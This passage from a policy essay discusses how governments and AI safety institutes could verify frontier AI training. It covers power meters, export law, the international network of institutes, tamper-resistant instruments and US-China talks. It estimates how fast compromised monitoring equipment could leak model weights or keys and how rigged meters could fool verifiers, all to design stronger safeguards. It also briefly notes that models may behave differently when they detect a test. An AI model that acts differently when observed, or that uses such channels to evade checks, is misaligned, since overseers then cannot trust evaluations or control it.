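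A secret is more likely to leak when more institutes hold it. If each institute has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, sharing it between two institutes gives a 4% chance of a leak that year, and sharing it among all ten gives an 18% chance.

Commercial secrets have a similar effect, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of its most informative evidence.

An article in Lawfare suggests a solution in which the recipient sees only a verified result, as with the sealed tests and zero-knowledge proofs described earlier. A British institute could tell its partners that a model had exceeded an agreed limit for biological risk without passing on any test answers. An operator could tell inspectors that its declared work accounted for 97% of its chips' time without showing them any customer's data.

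Institutes have to take one another's word for an answer unless they can judge how it was reached. They should therefore share their methods much more freely than their data. For a power meter, they could publish the detection software, the calibration procedure and the error rates, and keep the readings private. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly recommends limited exchanges between the United States and China about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities. It suggests holding the more sensitive exchanges in the official dialogue and the rest in unofficial meetings of experts.

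The monitoring equipment is a security problem in its own right, because it needs a connection to the machines that hold the secrets. How serious the problem is depends on how much data the equipment can send out. Suppose an attacker has taken over both the equipment and some of the software on the chips, and wants to steal a 200-gigabyte model:

| Equipment | Most it can send out | Time to steal the model |
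|---|---|---|
| Tap that copies a 400-gigabit cable | 50 gigabytes a second | 4 seconds |
| Current sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second, at 16 bits each | 2 kilobytes a second | About 3 years |
| The same sensor, reporting only "alarm" or "no alarm" each minute | 1 bit a minute | About 3 million years |

(To use a current sensor, the attacker would have to make the chips draw more or less power in a pattern that encoded the weights.)

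Taps should therefore fingerprint traffic inside the building and never export a raw copy of it. Even a meter that sends out one bit a minute could leak a short secret. An encryption key often has 256 bits, so the meter's alarm signal could leak one in a little over four hours. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights would need only that key to decrypt them. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping such keys off the monitored machines and by giving the verifier only one verdict a day, so that leaking a key would take more than eight months.

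Inspectors can also learn sensitive information just by being on site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that a visitor counting chips may notice which hardware a site uses, where it is vulnerable and what security system it has. The host can cover some equipment and choose the route, as hosts do in arms-control inspections, but it can't hide everything and still let the visitor count the chips.

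Existing security is too weak to dismiss these worries. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said in October that AI companies couldn't prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. A company's security chief would more likely see this as a reason to keep monitoring equipment out than as evidence that the equipment could add little to the existing risk. Stronger protection for model weights would help to settle this disagreement, because an operator that trusts its own defences can let more equipment in.

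Narrow answers don't work for sites whose existence is secret. A government might agree to inspections everywhere except at a few military data centres. The exemption would have to be small, because at the speeds used earlier, 5,000 exempt H100s could do a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in two months. The verifier would therefore have to count all the exempt compute as unexplained.

### When an inspection counts as an export

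Export law could stop a joint laboratory even if everyone involved wanted it to succeed. The US Commerce Department keeps a list of goods, software and technical knowledge that need a licence for export to some destinations. The list includes advanced AI chips and some encryption software. An American institute would need a licence to send a rack of Nvidia's best chips to Beijing for a joint experiment.

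Export rules also cover knowledge. When an American company reveals controlled technology to a foreign citizen, US law can treat this as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in California. Letting a foreigner examine a device can count too, if doing so reveals controlled technology. A Chinese engineer who opened a server to install a meter might therefore need an export licence. So might a foreign member of an American red team who needed a chip's internal documentation to attack it.

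The June order showed that the government can apply the same approach to AI models. Stan, citing Bloomberg, says it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to "any foreign national". That wording would cover a British government tester as well as a Chinese company. Washington relaxed many of its export rules for Britain and Australia in 2024 as part of the AUKUS defence partnership, but that doesn't help much if a special order can override it.

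China also restricts exporting technology and sending important data abroad. The records of a large training run could easily fall under these rules, so Chinese participants might also need permission to share them.

Partners can avoid much of this by working in public. American export rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can obtain, so open designs and published test results can cross borders without a licence. Bucknall and colleagues add that some proposed verification hardware doesn't depend on the details of the AI chip. Engineers can design a clip-on current sensor, for example, without seeing a chip's blueprints. Each country could try the sensor on its own chips and publish the readings.

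Separate trials would leave some questions unresolved. If China's sensors gave twice as many false alarms on Huawei chips as America's did on Nvidia chips, nobody would know whether the chips or the experimenters were responsible. Finding out would require visits, which need legal permission. American export rules already have an exception for equipment that the IAEA and the OPCW, the nuclear and chemical inspectorates, need for their work. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for approved AI verification trials, perhaps limited to a list of instruments and named staff. Work on the exception would have to start soon if governments want a trial in 2027.

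### Should the Network widen its work?

The Network could organise joint work on verification, as IFP recommends, but its members have chosen to focus on the science of evaluation. The United States supports this narrow remit. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI takes part in the Network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promised that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests there.

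Every national institute serves its own government, so CAISI may only be stating openly what the others assume. But IFP also recommends that the Network work with Chinese institutes, and the statement makes that harder. Beijing is unlikely to expect a welcome in a group whose founding member wants to counter authoritarian influence.

Foreign governments have another reason to hesitate to rely on the American centre's verdicts. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, now called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. If it declared that an American company had kept a promise to limit its training, officials abroad would want to know whether the White House had seen a draft of the verdict. They could worry less if other institutes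 had repeated the check, or if the centre had judged samples without knowing whose they were.

There is a strong case for keeping the Network's remit narrow. Ten governments can agree on how to report a margin of error without agreeing on whether anyone should limit AI. If the Network began to discuss inspections and treaty limits, it might lose the United States, the government with the most influence over the leading developers. It might also lose some goodwill from companies, which find it easier to lend a model to scientists than to inspectors. Bucknall and colleagues warn that political pressure can damage the scientific quality of international standards work. Members such as Canada and Kenya, which have no record of running models in the joint exercises, would also struggle to find engineers who understand both data-centre networks and cryptography.

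One reason to widen the Network's remit is that no other body is responsible for verification. If the Network leaves that work to the United States and the United Kingdom, the other eight members may have to accept or reject a finished system that they don't understand and that inspectors may want to install in their data centres. Smaller members could also do some of the work described earlier, such as hosting trials, without a large laboratory.

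The two sides are further apart on politics than on the technical work. How often a meter misclassifies inference as training is a question for measurement scientists, and a group with "Measurement" in its name can reasonably study it. The willing members could form a small working group on such questions, publish what they find and let the others join later. They would leave diplomats to decide what an agreement should limit and what should happen to a country that breaks it. This would let the group do useful work without asking Washington to endorse a treaty.

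The US government might object even to that, because a government that opposes limits on AI may not want tools that would make them easier to enforce. Trump has argued that AI companies should largely police themselves, and recently presided over the signing of a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Butcher reports. He has also said that slowing down would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

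This is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome, because no engineering can remove it. Even so, the tools have uses that don't depend on a treaty. Companies that have signed a voluntary accord will want to know whether their competitors are keeping to it. The administration's position may also be changing. According to The Straits Times, its new AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Someone will eventually have to check that those reports are complete.

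### Instruments that both rivals could trust

China and the United States would each distrust a meter that the other had built, with good reason. The host may suspect that a meter supplied by the verifier contains a hidden transmitter, while the verifier may suspect that one supplied by the host will report "no alarm" whatever the chips are doing. Bucknall and colleagues call the second kind of flaw a "verification backdoor", a secret weakness that lets a government appear to comply when it isn't.

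In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing describes the same mistrust over safety tests. Dong writes that Beijing can't separate tests based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Washington takes little comfort from a safety pledge that no outsider can verify. Dong also accuses the United States of using terms such as "frontier threshold" as tools of industrial policy, and argues that access to models depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. AISI's exclusion a month later suggests that even institutes within the American camp, such as Britain's, can be denied access.

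Dong thinks rivals can cooperate before they rebuild trust, though many people say trust must come first. Cold War arms control worked while trust was scarce because neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions. Dong therefore wants scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere to decide together which AI abilities to test, what evidence to require and how to run the checks without exposing model weights or trade secrets. Dong accepts that AI will remain political and that models may behave differently when they detect a test.

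If both sides help to design an instrument, neither has to accept the other's design. They would publish the circuit diagrams and software, and pay large rewards to outsiders who found flaws. Bucknall and colleagues recommend this kind of open development as a way to expose backdoors. It also means the designers have to build something that works even against a cheat who knows the design.

Open plans can't show that a particular device matches them. For that, the parties can use random selection. Suppose the visitors bring 20 identical meters. The host picks ten by lot and takes them apart, then installs the other ten. If the visitors had rigged five meters, the chance that the host opened none of them would be

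C(15,10) ÷ C(20,10) = 3,003 ÷ 184,756 ≈ 1.6%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The host would therefore have a 98% chance of opening at least one rigged meter. If its experts recognised only half of the rigged meters they opened, the chance of exposing the trick would fall to about 78%. And if the visitors had rigged just one meter, there would be a 50% chance that it went into the data centre. A government might take that gamble for a valuable enough secret, unless the penalty for being caught was severe.

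The draw also has to be fair. Each side can choose a secret number and give the other a commitment to it. Once both have done so, they reveal their numbers, add them, and use the total to pick the meters. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's.

Random selection catches tampering with a few devices, but not a flaw in the shared design, because every device would have it. Publishing the design deals with such flaws, so the parties need both measures. They would also have to ban software updates after the devices are selected, or inspect every update just as carefully, because an update could add a backdoor.

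The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, combined several of these ideas. As Bucknall and colleagues describe, it required the sensors to have an agreed resolution. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on using one of its own. A treaty on AI could similarly limit a meter's resolution so that it could detect training without revealing much about the model.

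All of this is much easier for a current sensor than for an AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on an alternative design called the Glass Perimeter, argues that a chip both sides trust is probably unworkable. It assumes that rivals will agree to physical inspections but that each will trust only its own chips. Cankaya avoids the problem in a similar way, using an optical splitter to send the same data to two devices, so each side can process it on hardware it made itself. The splitter is a simple piece of glass that divides the light in a cable, so inspectors have far less to check than they would in a processor.

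Working on verification with a rival may also be safer than the work the Network already does. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical cooperation and asked of each whether it could:

- advance dangerous AI abilities in general;
- help the rival more than oneself;
- expose other sensitive information;
- give the rival a chance to do harm.

Shared protocols, such as common definitions of an AI incident, and research on verification have been judged easier areas for cooperation than evaluations or shared infrastructure. Verification mostly confirms something the developer already knows. A method for proving that a training run used 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, doesn't help anyone train a better model. An evaluation, by contrast, can uncover a new ability, and a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge.

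That conclusion suggests governments need not begin with evaluations and leave verification until relations improve. But it concerns research, and the risks grow when the equipment goes into a working data centre. A shared laboratory with old chips and a public model would carry few of those risks, so rivals could sensibly start there.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China resumed talks on AI safety in 2026, after a single official meeting in Geneva in 2024. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new dialogue at their Beijing summit in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* presents it as significant that China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

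On September 20, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency". Sedensky notes that Chinese state media said only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the talks are taking place amid accusations of AI theft, although some experts think the countries could work together on cybersecurity and crisis management.

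Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two governments' accounts:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026 | The countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" |
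| Specific promise | A communication channel for incidents | Joint efforts to prevent misuse and abuse |
| Principle | | AI must stay under human control |

The agreement contains no limits on AI, no inspections and no penalties. Lonergan therefore calls it a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to reduce the risk that rivals misread each other. On November 6, Lonergan was still discussing what the coming exchange should cover first.

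An incident channel could still become useful for verification, because one government could use it to ask about an alarm before accusing the other. Officials who had already used the channel to explain a runaway AI agent would find it easier to explain an odd meter reading. For now, though, each government decides which incidents to mention, so the other can't treat silence as evidence that nothing has happened.

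Researchers have gone further than their governments. On November 24, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by 12 Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* explores how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into claims specific enough to check. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. The names seem to match the audits, cryptographic proofs and monitored hardware described in earlier sections. The paper also considers how to do research and development on verification that both countries would trust.

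Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry. The paper doesn't commit either government to anything. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both this paper and the Bucknall paper, so the two are not fully independent evidence that verification is a good subject for cooperation. Still, Chinese and Western specialists have now published an agreed list of methods that official negotiators could start from.

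Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more with each other than researchers from any other pair of countries do, and that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. Their governments have cooperated much less.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification to argue that technical work should start even when a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. The exchange could begin with open designs and published data, which would avoid most problems with clearances and export licences. Both governments would still need to issue visas and let their specialists talk.
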